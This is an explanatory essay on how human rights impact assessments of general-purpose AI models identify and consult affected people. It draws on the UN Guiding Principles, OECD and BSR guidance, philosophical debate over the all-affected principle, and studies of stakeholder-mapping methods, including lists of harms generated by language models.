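# Identifying and Consulting Affected People in Impact Assessments of General-Purpose AI

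## What is an impact assessment of a general-purpose AI model, and why consult the people affected?

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a process for identifying, ranking and addressing a project's or product's effects on internationally recognised human rights, such as privacy, health and freedom from discrimination. Companies have commissioned HRIAs of mines and, more recently, of technology. A central part of an HRIA is consulting the people whose rights could be affected, or someone who can speak for them.

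A general-purpose AI model, also known as a foundation model, has many possible uses, most of them chosen after its release by people other than its developers. One example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI built and used to run its chatbot ChatGPT. These models can write computer code, translate speech or summarise research papers, and other companies use them to build products that the original engineers may never hear about.

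### From the data supplier to the person at the end

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) divides the path from a model's creation to its use into five stages: data suppliers, model developers, "downstream developers" who build products on the model, deployers, and individual users. BSR is a nonprofit consultancy that carries out such assessments for companies, and its members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so it has inside knowledge of the industry but also an interest in it.

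For a tool that sorts job applications, a supplier collects text and pays workers to label it, and the developer trains a model on that text. A software firm then builds a CV-sorting product on the model. The employer that buys and uses the product is the deployer, and one of the employer's recruiters is the user. The applicant never uses the system and may not know that it exists, but is affected by it, and so is an affected non-user. The five stages end with the user and leave out the applicant, although BSR does say that generative AI will affect people who do not use it.

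Real companies work at more than one stage. OpenAI, for example, supplies data, develops models and deploys them. The terms also differ between institutions. Under the EU's AI Act, the employer in this example is a "deployer". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses "deployment" to mean making a system available, so it would class the employer as a user. The OECD explains the difference in a note to its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

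The developer is best able to change the model but usually knows the least about where it will be used. BSR observes that most uses of a model are still undetermined during training, and that output harmful in one setting may be acceptable in another. If the developer releases the model openly for anyone to download, it knows even less about how people use it. The employer knows its own applicants and vacancies, but may have neither the money nor the technical skill to fix a fault in the model.

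BSR concludes that developers cannot deal with every risk at the model level. The UN human rights office's B-Tech project applies human rights standards to technology companies. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the project regards thorough work by the developers of advanced models as an important basis for managing risk along the whole chain. The two positions differ in emphasis but are compatible. A developer cannot foresee every use, but a fault it leaves in the model passes to everyone who builds on it, and retraining is expensive.

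### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) established the expectation that companies will assess their effects on people. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in June 2011, and they apply to every company, whatever its size or sector. They create no new obligations in international law, though some legislators have since passed laws that impose similar duties.

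Principle 17 describes human rights due diligence, a continuing cycle in which a company assesses its impacts, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and reports on them. An HRIA belongs to the first part of that cycle. A company may include due diligence in its ordinary risk management, provided it considers risks to rights-holders as well as risks to itself. Without this condition, a company could overlook the harm to a rejected applicant who never learns that software made the decision, because that applicant will not sue or complain to a newspaper.

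Under Principle 18 of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company's assessment should "involve meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups and other relevant stakeholders", "as appropriate" for its size, its type of operation and the setting in which it works. The official commentary gives the purpose of assessment as understanding "the specific impacts on specific people". It lists the usual steps as studying the human rights situation before the activity starts, identifying who may be affected, listing the relevant rights, and projecting how the activity could harm those people. The company should repeat the assessment before major decisions, such as a product launch, and at intervals afterwards. It should consult people directly, in a way that allows for language and other barriers. Where this is not possible, it may use "reasonable alternatives",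 such as consulting independent experts and human rights defenders.

The phrases "as appropriate" and "not possible" are still open to interpretation, and a developer with a billion users could rely heavily on both to limit consultation. Principle 18 also doesn't define "meaningful", but the OECD does. It considers engagement meaningful when it is two-way, both sides act in good faith, and the company responds to what it hears. People should get timely, truthful and complete information, and a chance to give their views before the company makes major decisions that may affect them. Even a survey with many responses would fail this test as a consultation about whether to launch if the company sent it after launch.

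Under Principle 19, the company must then act on the findings. It should give responsibility to people at the right level, and its budgets and decision-making should allow them to respond. Since no company can fix everything at once, under Principle 24 it should start with the impacts that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to remedy.

Severity has three components. Scale is how serious the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and remediability is how far it can be put right. The OECD gives an AI example of each. A system that determines the length of criminal sentences can do harm of great scale, even to a single defendant. Biased recommendations in a welfare service have wide scope if they cut off payments to thousands of families. A chatbot that advises a user to commit self-harm may cause irreversible injury. The OECD also considers likelihood, and expects companies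 to monitor both rare but very severe harms and common but milder ones.

This ranking works less well for a general-purpose model. When BSR tried to apply it to generative AI as a whole, it found that scope, the number of people a harm reaches, would almost always be very large, while scale and remediability depended on the situation. Scope then does little to separate one harm from another, so the ranking depends on how severe each harm is and whether it can be repaired. An engineer at the developer is poorly placed to judge either.

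An assessment's name roughly indicates how much consultation it involved. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) explains that practitioners generally expect a "human rights impact assessment" to include direct engagement with affected people and to go deeper than a "human rights assessment". BSR's own study of the generative AI value chain, for which it interviewed people from industry, researchers and civil society organisations, is called a "human rights assessment". These terms are used loosely, however, so readers have to check the methods section to find out whether an assessor spoke to affected people.

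### Whose rights, and whose harm?

A stakeholder is anyone who affects a company's activities or is affected by them, including investors, regulators and campaign groups. A rights-holder is a person or group whose human rights the company's activities, products or services affect or could affect. All rights-holders are stakeholders, as BSR's *Conducting Stakeholder Engagement* (2025) points out, but many stakeholders are not rights-holders. A digital rights organisation, for example, may know a great deal about automated hiring even if none of its staff have lost a job because of it. A company can therefore consult many stakeholders without consulting any rights-holders. Definitions also vary between documents. The OECD limits "relevant stakeholders" to those with rights or interests that could be harmed, and to their legitimate representatives, which is much closer to the meaning of rights-holder.

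A company's connection to a harm determines whether the harm belongs in its assessment. The Guiding Principles recognise three kinds of connection, and the OECD illustrates each with an invented company.

A company *causes* a harm when its own conduct produces it. Suppose Company V trains a generative model partly on its subscribers' private data, without properly informing them, and fails to stop the model from leaking that data in its answers. Company V is causing harm to its subscribers' privacy, so it must stop and provide a remedy.

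A company *contributes* to a harm when it substantially helps or encourages someone else to cause it. In an OECD example, Company X sells software that monitors workers' emails and flags negative remarks about their employer. A warehouse operator with a reported fine for unlawful union-busting buys it and uses it to identify and dismiss people it believes are organising a union. Company X has contributed, because the product's intended use was likely to cause harm, the design lacked safeguards, and the customer's record was a warning. It must end its contribution, help to remedy the damage, and use its leverage (its ability to change the other party's behaviour). If a university instead gets the software for a study of productivity and secretly uses it to monitor its own staff, Company X has not contributed, because it had no reason to expect harm from the stated purpose or the customer.

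A company is *directly linked* to a harm when a business partner causes it and the harm is tied to the company's own product, service or operations. For example, Company Y is developing a system to detect skin cancer and buys its training images from a supplier whose workers label graphic pictures all day, with no psychological support. Company Y did not cause or contribute to the workers' distress. It should still press the supplier to change, though it does not have to remedy the harm itself. If Company Y keeps buying the images and does nothing, it may come to contribute to the harm.

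The skin cancer case shows that an assessment may have to include people beyond the patients and doctors who are the obvious ones to consult, such as the labellers, who are easy to overlook. In the surveillance case, the verdict on Company X depended on what the software was for and who was buying it. This is a problem for the developer of a general-purpose model, because the model has no single intended use. The OECD accepts that such a developer might have links to harms caused through hundreds or thousands of business relationships. It advises finding the general areas where the risk is greatest and starting there, taking into account misuse that the company could reasonably foresee.

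### Two reasons for consulting

Affected people know things that the assessor does not. Under the United Nations commentary on Principle 18, companies should consult them for this reason, so that they can assess their impacts accurately. The OECD gives the example of a company building AI for healthcare, which might learn from medical professionals and patient groups that being able to interpret a result matters more to them than a marginal gain in accuracy. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this preference. This kind of knowledge can be hard to collect, though. BSR reports that companies may see people's lack of technical background as a barrier, and that responsible AI staff are not always equipped to draw out what people know from experience.

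The other reason for consulting people is that they have a claim to be heard in decisions that may harm them, whether or not they tell the company anything new. The commentary on Principle 18 does not state this reason explicitly. The OECD's definition of meaningful engagement reflects it more clearly, because it requires good faith, full information and a hearing before the decision, and a company that only wanted facts would not need all of these. The OECD adds that in some jurisdictions engagement may be a right in itself, and cites patients' consent to the use of AI in their treatment. The claim is strongest in free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), the right of Indigenous peoples to agree to or refuse a project that affects their lands or rights.

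Companies also have commercial motives for consulting affected people, such as improving their products and reputation. But these motives give a company little reason to seek out people who will never be its customers.

An assessor can often gain knowledge and honour people's claim to be consulted in the same meeting, and guidance documents tend to treat these two reasons as one. But they call for different methods. If the aim is knowledge, the assessor should look for the best-informed people, and a lawyer who has handled two hundred hiring disputes may be more useful than any one job applicant. Interviews can stop when they no longer turn up anything new, and old complaints and court records can supply some of the information. If the aim is to honour a claim, the lawyer's expertise doesn't matter unless the applicants chose the lawyer to speak for them. The twentieth applicant has as good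 a claim as the first, even if both say the same thing, and the company owes the applicants an explanation of what it did with their views.

A large random sample of the public gives everyone an equal chance of being heard, which partly meets their claim to a hearing, but it is a poor way to find uncommon harms. If a group makes up a thousandth of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain one member of it on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. An assessor who wants to know what happens to that group has to seek out its members.

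How good the fallback in Principle 18 looks therefore depends on the reason for consulting. Independent experts can supply much of the missing knowledge, but it is far less clear that they can satisfy affected people's claim to be heard.

Both reasons depend on the assessor being able to find the people concerned, which is harder for a general-purpose model than for the projects for which companies first developed these methods. A mine has a site and neighbours, so the assessor can start with a map, follow the river downstream and the haul road to the port, and list the villages. When a developer trains a model, there is no equivalent site to start from. The assessor can already reach some of the people affected, including the data labellers, the writers whose work is in the training data and the households that share a water supply with the data centre. But nobody can yet identify the applicants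 whom a hiring tool will reject, because nobody has built the tool. BSR says that the rights-holders may number in the billions. Applicants are easier to find once an employer has installed the tool and knows who has applied. By then the developer has chosen the data and trained the model, so the applicants' views come too late to influence either decision easily. Practitioners are still working on this timing problem. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that B-Tech and BSR launched a joint programme in July 2026 on building human rights due diligence into the design of AI products.

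## Who counts as affected when a model can be used for almost anything?

Suppose an employer uses a model to sort job applications, a school uses the same model to tutor pupils in mathematics, and a fraudster uses it to imitate company directors' voices. The model's developer may have planned for the tutoring, heard about the hiring from a customer and learned of the fraud from the police. The applicants, pupils and fraud victims have little in common apart from the model. Other people have a claim on the developer however the model is used, because they wrote the text it learned from or live beside its data centres.

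### Seven groups with a claim

For each group, an assessor needs to know whether anyone could identify its members before release, how directly harm reaches them, and who controls the step where that harm happens.

| Group | Identifiable before release? | Causal path | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose data or work trained the model | Partly: known authors, but few of the people who posted online | Direct: the developer copies and uses their work | Developer, and platforms that supply data |
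| Data labellers | Yes, from contractors' records | Direct: the task itself can do harm | Contractor, on terms the developer can influence |
| Communities near data centres | Yes, once someone has chosen the sites | Physical and local, for example through water use | Data-centre operator, often a separate company |
| Users | Only as kinds of people | Direct: they read the output and act on it | Developer and deployer |
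| Affected non-users | Rarely | Through a deployer's decision about them | Mainly the deployer |
| Targets of misuse | Almost never | Through a wrongdoer's deliberate act | The wrongdoer, though safeguards can get in the way |
| People touched only through wide social change | Only in the sense that it could be anyone | Long, with many other causes | No single organisation |

The groups overlap. A translator may have old work in the training data, use the chatbot for first drafts, and lose commissions to it.

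People who produced a model's training data may have a claim whether or not the model harms them. *The Right to AI* (2025) lists producing the data as one of four separate grounds for a right to take part in decisions about AI. On that view, a novelist whose books trained the model has a claim even if her sales never fall.

The people a developer can find before release are mostly those involved in making the model, but the harms on public record fall mostly on others. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) combined two public databases of AI incidents and kept the 499 in which a generative system was at fault. Two of the researchers coded each incident for who suffered, how, and what went wrong. Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not knowingly dealt with the system, such as the subject of a faked pornographic video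 or a magazine swamped with machine-written stories. Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 incidents. Problems with how developers collected and used data accounted for 86. Three incidents involved the resources that models consume, the category closest to the concerns of a data centre's neighbours.

Those counts are a poor guide to how much harm each group suffers. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so a slow loss of trade or a falling water table will seldom appear in them. Deepfakes are also more newsworthy than data cleaning, and when a report left out the outcome, the coders assumed the worst case. An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite pattern, with most harm falling on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself, but some of it may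 come from method, since the earlier team used language models to do the classifying. Even so, a developer that consulted only its users would not hear from the people depicted in those deepfakes.

### From the people actually affected to everyone

Political philosophers have long argued over a similar question about who should have a vote. One answer is the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) defines it as the view that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Most of this debate concerns governments, but *The Principle of Affected Interests* (Fung, 2013) extends the principle to private corporations and other organisations whose actions "regularly or deeply" affect people's interests. A company that consults people offers them much less than a vote, but it still has to decide whom to include.

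The simplest rule is to count the people whom the decision actually affects. The philosopher Robert Goodin criticized this rule in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) because different decisions affect different people. Lagerspetz sets out his argument in detail in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015). Suppose our developer is considering whether to block its model from sorting job applications. If it blocks this use, firms that planned to sell hiring tools lose business. If it does nothing, those firms carry on as before and the tools start sorting applicants. Under the actual-effect rule, only the group whose situation changes is entitled to a say, but nobody knows which group that is until the developer has decided, when it is too late to consult them.

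Goodin's solution is to count everyone whom the decision could *possibly* affect, which includes both the firms and the applicants. But this also brings in many other people, because any hour or dollar spent on one thing could have gone to another. The engineers who built the tutor could have built something for nurses, so nurses had an interest in that choice too. Goodin accepts that this means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He grants that this is impractical and looks for workable approximations, such as international law under which affected people could claim compensation.

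The conclusion that everyone counts sounds less absurd for a general-purpose model than for a town council, given BSR's estimate that the model's rights-holders may number in the billions. But Lagerspetz points out that people wanted the principle in order to draw a boundary, and on Goodin's reading it no longer draws one. An assessor would still have to decide whom to consult.

Including too many people may also do harm. Goodin thinks it cannot, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters act on prejudice, trivial interests and a wish to run their neighbours' lives. In Lagerspetz's example, a thousand affected people vote alongside a million unaffected people, and the million decide the matter for the thousand. Something similar could happen in a public survey about hiring software if few of the respondents had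 ever been assessed by it.

### Ways of narrowing the group

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius thinks Goodin's dilemma is a false one. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, he counts only the people who have something at stake in the choice actually being made, and excludes those who would have had a stake only in some other choice. Suppose one policy gives group X ten units of benefit and takes ten from group Y, while another gives X five and leaves Y as it was. Arrhenius compares the policies with each other. Y has ten units at stake and X has five, whichever policy is chosen, so we can name both groups in advance. If we instead compared each policy with the present, Goodin's problem would return, because Y would seem to be affected only by the first.

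I think it is most useful for an assessor to ask who is affected by a particular decision, rather than by a model. A decision to release the model at all may affect nearly everyone. A decision to let it copy a voice from a short recording matters most to people whom fraudsters could impersonate or deceive, and to people who are losing their speech and want to keep their own voice. If the developer is choosing which languages to test an AI tutor in, the affected group is pupils who speak those languages. Miller similarly argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that who takes part, whom the decisions cover and which issues are open for decision have to be settled together.

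The weakness is that the developer writes the list of decisions. If "do not build this" is not on the list, people with a stake in that option have nothing to be consulted about. Goodin saw this problem and wanted everyone to have a vote on which proposals come forward as well as on the proposals themselves.

Arrhenius would also accept adjusting people's influence to the probability that they have something at stake. This comes close to a rule of *foreseeable* effect. His example is Barsebäck, a nuclear plant on the Swedish coast with all of Copenhagen inside a 40-kilometre radius. The Danes had hardly any influence over where Sweden put it. A serious accident was always unlikely, but it was easy to tell from a map who would suffer from one.

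A model's developer can usually foresee what kinds of people will be affected, but not which individuals. It can expect fraudsters to imitate executives, since several companies in the incident data had already lost money this way, but it cannot say which executives will be next. That is still a good deal of foresight, and Li and colleagues classed only six of their 499 incidents as failures to anticipate a plausible use, although outsiders can seldom tell what a developer anticipated. The test has to be what a developer could reasonably have foreseen, the standard the OECD applies to misuse, because a developer that never looks for harm will foresee very little of it.

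Another reply is to count everyone but give more weight to those with more to lose. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle* that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, would make people's claims proportional to their essential interests in directing and developing their own lives. A cruder version counts only people who face severe effects.

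Weighting people by their stake is circular in practice. Assessors consult people partly to find out how badly something could hurt them, so a group whose harm nobody yet understands would start with a low weight and might never get the chance to correct it. A threshold also excludes small harms that reach many people, such as an AI tutor teaching a million pupils a slightly wrong method. Severity works better for deciding whom to consult first, which is closer to its role in the Guiding Principles.

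The main rival to the all-affected principle gives a say to those *subject* to a decision. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, describes the two principles as the front-runners. For a state, the people subject to a law are those it binds. Arrhenius doubts that this group is much smaller than the group of people affected. He argues that Sweden's seat-belt law binds him even if he never gets into a car, because he would be liable if he did, and that South Africa's laws bind everyone on earth in the same sense. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, adds that states already claim the right to prosecute foreigners who, while abroad, counterfeit the state's currency or plan terrorism.

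A developer makes no laws, and the people it most obviously binds are its users, through its terms of service. Counting only users as affected would leave out job applicants rejected with the model's help and victims of fraud committed with it. Defining affected people as those an organization binds works better for deployers. An employer, for example, has power over its applicants, who must accept its procedure or look elsewhere.

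The last candidate criterion is a *link to the company's own conduct*, in any of the three forms that the Guiding Principles recognise. It works well for deciding which company has a duty to consult someone, but less well for slow social change. If the models of fifty developers together reduce the demand for translators, each developer can truthfully say that its part was small.

Everyone affected can be included without having the same kind of influence, and much of the alarm about including everyone comes from assuming otherwise. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that four suitors are all affected by a woman's choice of husband, yet nobody thinks they should vote on it. Arrhenius agrees, and answers that she should have a veto while the suitors may plead their case. Influence can also be passive, as in Fung and Gray's example of a rule that obliges decision-makers to review what they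 are doing to people. By the same reasoning, a developer might owe its labellers a say over their tasks and owe the wider public an honest published account of the risks. But publishing an account is much cheaper than talking with people, and a company in a hurry will find reasons to think it is enough.

### Twelve interviews with "secondary stakeholders"

Philosophers mostly argue about who *should* count. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed twelve secondary stakeholders about what taking part in AI is like. They define secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. They chose three people from each of four roles (researchers, developers, activists and data workers), though several fitted more than one. Each interview took about an hour by video, and the paper gives participants pseudonyms.

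One framework for judging participation is a three-rung ladder adapted from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation. On the lowest rung, people are informed, meaning they know and understand enough to decide whether to take part. On the second, they can consent or refuse without coercion. On the third, they have agency, meaning they can shape both their participation and its results. Each rung requires the ones below it.

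The people interviewed differed in how much they knew about their role in training AI and in how easily they could refuse it. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator of an online community, knew that its content was being used to train language models, but she could refuse only by leaving a community she cared about. Fiona, a paid content moderator, signed a contract after seeing samples of "slightly challenging" material, and then spent her days on gruesome footage of the war in her home country. She had not realised that her work was training an AI system. Katie labelled images on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, until a batch of photographs of border crossings made her wonder what they were for. She could have turned the task down at any time, but without knowing its purpose she had no reason to. Falen, a clinician who labelled therapy sessions for a mental health company,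 was the only contented data worker. The company let her swap a distressing session for another.

The paper identifies three types of people in these accounts: the reluctant data contributor, the unsupported activist, and the well-intentioned practitioner who tries to do right by both. The practitioners' experiences matter most for impact assessment. Sean, who builds tools for farmers, learned in the field what they needed, then took a model back to them and revised it on their advice. Maddie, who trains models on public datasets, had no way to reach the people who wrote them. She published explanatory articles online and hoped some of those people would read them, but called the effort "hollow". The usual methods worked only when the researcher could meet the people concerned.

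Twelve interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and the team doesn't claim that they do. The choice of interviewees is a more serious limitation. Half were researchers and developers, who are seldom the ones at risk. The definition requires some influence on AI systems, so it excludes a job applicant who only receives a rejection. The team advertised through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums for people who had taken part in AI within the past two years, so anyone who had never realised they were taking part was unlikely to reply.

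### People who do not know, and people who are not affected yet

Any consultation that waits for people to come forward will also miss those who don't know they are affected, including some who never see how the model was made. The Carnegie Mellon team behind the incident study then surveyed 960 people in the United States for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave participants scenarios about an invented chatbot and asked what could go wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in the output, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of problems earlier in the process, such as how developers collect data. The researchers measured knowledge of risks in general and did not ask participants whether their own writing was in a training set, which few could have answered.

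People who wanted to find out whether a model affects them would struggle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose, and the average was about 41 out of 100. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect. This is roughly the information that an author, a neighbour of a data centre or a rejected applicant would need. Disclosure can also decline over time. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

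Other people do not know when a model is used in ways that affect them. An employer may not tell applicants that software ranked them, and the subject of a deepfake may not see it until after others have. Even an applicant who knows about the software sees only her own result. If it marks down people with gaps in their employment, she would need to compare hundreds of applications to see the pattern. Harm can also build up slowly. A pupil who relies on an AI tutor for years and never learns to work through a problem alone has no single incident to report.

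A lack of complaints is only weak evidence that a product is harmless, because the people it affects may not know that it has affected them. Someone has to tell them before an assessor can consult them, and often only the deployer can do so.

The group of affected people also changes after a model is released. New deployers affect people nobody had considered, and those people adapt. In a small example from the incident data, several magazines closed their online submissions because editors could not keep up with the number of machine-written stories, so writers who had never used a chatbot lost a place to send their work. To foresee that, a developer would have had to predict what its users would do, how editors would respond, and who depended on those editors. A developer also cannot take back a model once it has let people download it. Where the tool behind a faked nude image was known,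 Li and colleagues found that it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion.

Fung argues that the principle should never fix the boundary permanently, and that people's standing to influence an organisation should grow or shrink with its effects on them. To follow that advice, an assessor needs information about how people are using the model, and the developer and its customers hold most of it.

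### One model, three uses

The rules come apart when we apply them to the employer, the school and the fraudster from the start of this section.

| Rule | Hiring | Tutoring | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect | Applicants whom the tool has already sorted | Pupils who have already used the tutor | People whom the fraudster has already deceived or impersonated |
| Foreseeable effect | Likely applicants to employers that buy such tools | Pupils, and teachers whose work the tutor changes | The kinds of people and firms that fraudsters already target |
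| Possible effect | Anyone who might ever look for work | Anyone who might ever study, or compete with someone who did | Anyone with money or a recorded voice |
| Severe effect | Applicants whom one fault shuts out at many employers | Pupils whom the tutor badly misleads or distresses | Victims who lose their savings or their good name |
| Subjection to a decision | Applicants, who must accept the employer's procedure | Pupils, if the school makes the tutor compulsory | Nobody, since a fraudster has no authority over the victim |
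| Link to the developer's conduct | Applicants, if the developer supplies the employer or its software firm | Pupils, if the developer supplies the school | Victims, if weak safeguards helped the fraudster; otherwise disputed |

Before release, the actual-effect row is empty in all three columns, so the rule doesn't help during the only period when the developer can still change the model easily. After release, it identifies the people best able to describe the model's effects. The severe-effect row leaves out the teachers whose work the tutor changes, so an assessor who started from severe harm would probably never consult them. Labellers, authors and the data centre's neighbours would belong in every column, because the developer's dealings with them affect them before anyone uses the model. The developer therefore cannot cite uncertainty about what its customers will do as a reason to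 leave them out.

No row is good enough alone. The most workable combination uses foreseeable effect to decide who counts, the link to conduct to decide which company must consult them, and severity to decide the order of consultation. The Guiding Principles come close to this with their term "potentially affected groups". The combination works well for the applicants and the pupils, because an employer or a school will eventually hold a list of their names. It works less well for the fraud victims, because only the fraudster will ever have a list of them, even though the harm to them is foreseeable and can be severe. The developer can still talk to people who lost money to similar frauds before its model existed.

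## How do assessors get from "everyone" to a list of people to consult?

After deciding which kinds of people count, an assessor still has to turn categories such as "job applicants" or "fraud victims" into a list of people to consult, and no developer can consult every kind of person its model might affect. Three published methods explain how to draw up such a list. All three are meant for digital products, but each relies on information that the developer of a general-purpose model often lacks, such as what the product is for or where people will use it.

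### Three published methods

*Cross-Cutting* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020) adapts the Danish Institute for Human Rights' general HRIA guidance on consultation to digital products. It offers no standard list of people to consult, because the right list depends on the product's intended use, the impacts the company expects and the countries the product will reach. The assessor starts with the rights-holders, the bodies that have duties towards them (such as governments and the company itself) and anyone else with useful knowledge, and asks the first people she finds whom else she should talk to. This technique, called snowballing, is particularly useful for reaching marginalised people.

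She then places each group on a "power map", with one axis for how much influence the group has over the product and the other for how much the product could affect it. For a hiring tool, the employer's directors have a lot of influence and little at stake, while applicants have the reverse. She pays special attention to groups like the applicants. If she leaves a group out, her report must give the reason.

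Neither technique works well on a model with no fixed use. Almost everyone on earth has little influence over the model, and the assessor cannot tell how much it could affect them until she knows how people will use it. Kernell and Veiberg also stress local knowledge, because online hate speech, for example, often uses coded language that only someone familiar with the place will recognise. A model that goes on sale in most of the world on the same day will be used in too many places for one team to know. When a product is at too early a stage to identify specific rights-holders, Kernell and Veiberg advise turning to representatives or experts. For a general-purpose model, that stage can last until release or well beyond it.

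Consultation comes later in the Council of Europe's non-binding *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (HUDERIA, 2024). The team first records the system's purpose, the settings in which people will use it, its data and who may be affected. It looks for risk factors in the application (the sector, the law, any history of discrimination), in the design, and in the deployment, such as how well the deployer trains its staff. It then makes a first estimate of how severe and probable each harm is. At a step called triage, the team decides how much more assessment the system needs.

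If the team goes on to consult people, it follows five steps:

1. Analyse who the stakeholders are.
2. Reflect on how the team's own background limits what it can see.
3. Set objectives for the consultation.
4. Choose a method that suits the people concerned.
5. Carry it out and document it.

In the first step, the team pays particular attention to people who are at disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable to harm, or have little power over how the system is designed and used. In the second step, which is unusual in guidance of this kind, team members ask how their own education, income and employer affect their ability to notice who might be harmed. For example, well-paid engineers assessing a hiring tool might ask whether any of them has recently applied for many jobs without getting a reply.

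HUDERIA's weakness is the order of these stages. If the team judges at triage that the impacts are insignificant or unlikely, it can stop before it has spoken to anyone outside. The Council of Europe wanted to spare low-risk systems a heavy process, which is reasonable for a spelling checker. But the order is circular in the same way as weighting people by their stake, since a low estimate excludes the people who could correct it. The estimate is also hard to make for a general-purpose model, because the developer has to guess most of how the model will be applied and deployed.

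The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* concentrates on how a company should treat the people it consults. Its three elements are a shared purpose, a trustworthy process and visible impact. According to BSR's early 2025 summary, the company and outsiders first agree what the consultation is for, and the company makes sure that the managers who would have to act on the findings support it. The company then decides whom to consult, when and how. It looks for people the product affects, people involved in making or supplying it, and people with relevant expertise, with a focus on marginalised groups. Afterwards it tells participants which of their suggestions it took up, which it did not and why, and gives them a chance to respond.

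ECNL wrote the framework for designers of products and services, who can start consulting while the product is still an idea. The framework relies less on knowing the place affected than the Danish guidance does, but it still needs a decision for people to discuss. A developer can ask about a decision it controls, such as whether to let the model copy voices. Visible impact is harder to achieve. The developer can tell job applicants that it changed how the model responds to requests to rank people, but it cannot promise that an employer's software will treat them differently.

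### Starting from likely uses

A developer that has no fixed use to assess can list some likely uses and treat each as a separate product. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that does this for people who build applications by writing instructions to a language model. The tool summarises the instructions, and a language model generates possible uses, then the stakeholders in each use, then the possible harms to each stakeholder. The person building the application can edit the results or add to them. A similar tool, ExploreGen, generates possible uses and sorts them by the EU AI Act's risk categories, according to *RiskLens* (2026).

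The order matters because who is affected depends on the use. Teachers get onto the list only after someone has written down "tutoring", and asylum seekers are left off if nobody thinks of translating asylum interviews. The developer therefore has to keep looking for new uses after release. The Council of Europe recommends reviewing an assessment as new applications and forms of misuse emerge.

Assessors can look for affected people in public complaints, but some groups complain more visibly than others. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) classifies AI harms described in Reddit posts. Reddit's users tend to be young, male, American and highly educated. A pensioner who sent money to a scammer using a cloned voice, for example, is unlikely to have posted about it there. The classification therefore probably under-represents harms to older people, women, people who do not speak English and marginalised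 communities.

An assessor can also start with people instead of uses, looking first for those who would find it hardest to foresee, resist or recover from a harm. *AI Harmonics* (2025) offers some support for this approach. In its count of AI incidents by group affected, users and vulnerable groups suffered the most harm, and vulnerable groups had the most incidents of physical harm (22, against 14 for users). These counts depend heavily on the database and on how the coders sort people. A teenager harmed by a chatbot, for example, is both a user and vulnerable. The incident study by Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that generative AI mostly harmed people who had not knowingly interacted with it. A better reason to start with vulnerable people is that the same harm is more severe for someone who cannot recover from it.

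But vulnerability alone does not shorten the list much. Kernell and Veiberg include women, children, older people, minorities, migrants and people with disabilities among those who may be vulnerable, and together these groups make up most of humanity. The assessor has to ask what each group is vulnerable *to*, which again depends on how the AI is used. Vulnerable people may also take more time and money to reach, for example if they cannot join a video call.

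### Lists written by language models

Language models can produce long lists of stakeholders and harms in minutes. Three research teams have tested how good these lists are, but only for systems with a fixed use.

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) applied GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to five scenarios: hiring, loans, disease diagnosis, moderation of social media posts and monitoring of employees' messages. The researchers listed the stakeholders for hiring themselves, gave GPT-3 that list as an example to generate lists for the other four scenarios, and refined the results. They then made a grid with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each way the system could go wrong, such as rejecting a qualified applicant. For every cell, the tool wrote the opening of a short story in which "you" are that stakeholder. GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers completed the stories by describing a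 harm.

This produced 4,113 descriptions. The researchers judged 7% of them not meaningful, mostly because they made no sense, and crowd workers had written more than half of these meaningless descriptions. GPT-3 and the crowd came up with about equally varied harms, but GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and lost opportunities, while the crowd wrote more about damaged reputations and stereotypes. For monitoring employees' messages, the two together found about 19 kinds of harm per stakeholder, compared with about 14 for either alone. Nine responsible AI specialists reviewed the results and found stakeholders and harms that they believed they would have missed. They also noted that the tool could replace the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reading through them.

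The code for AHA! was not public, so Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024), in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, built an open version called AFRIA. They used the same five scenarios with a later model, GPT-3.5, and no crowd workers. AFRIA filled 2,189 cells, and they report that 93.7% contained meaningful harms, leaving out cells in which the story itself had gone wrong. Counting those as failures lowers the share to about 85%.

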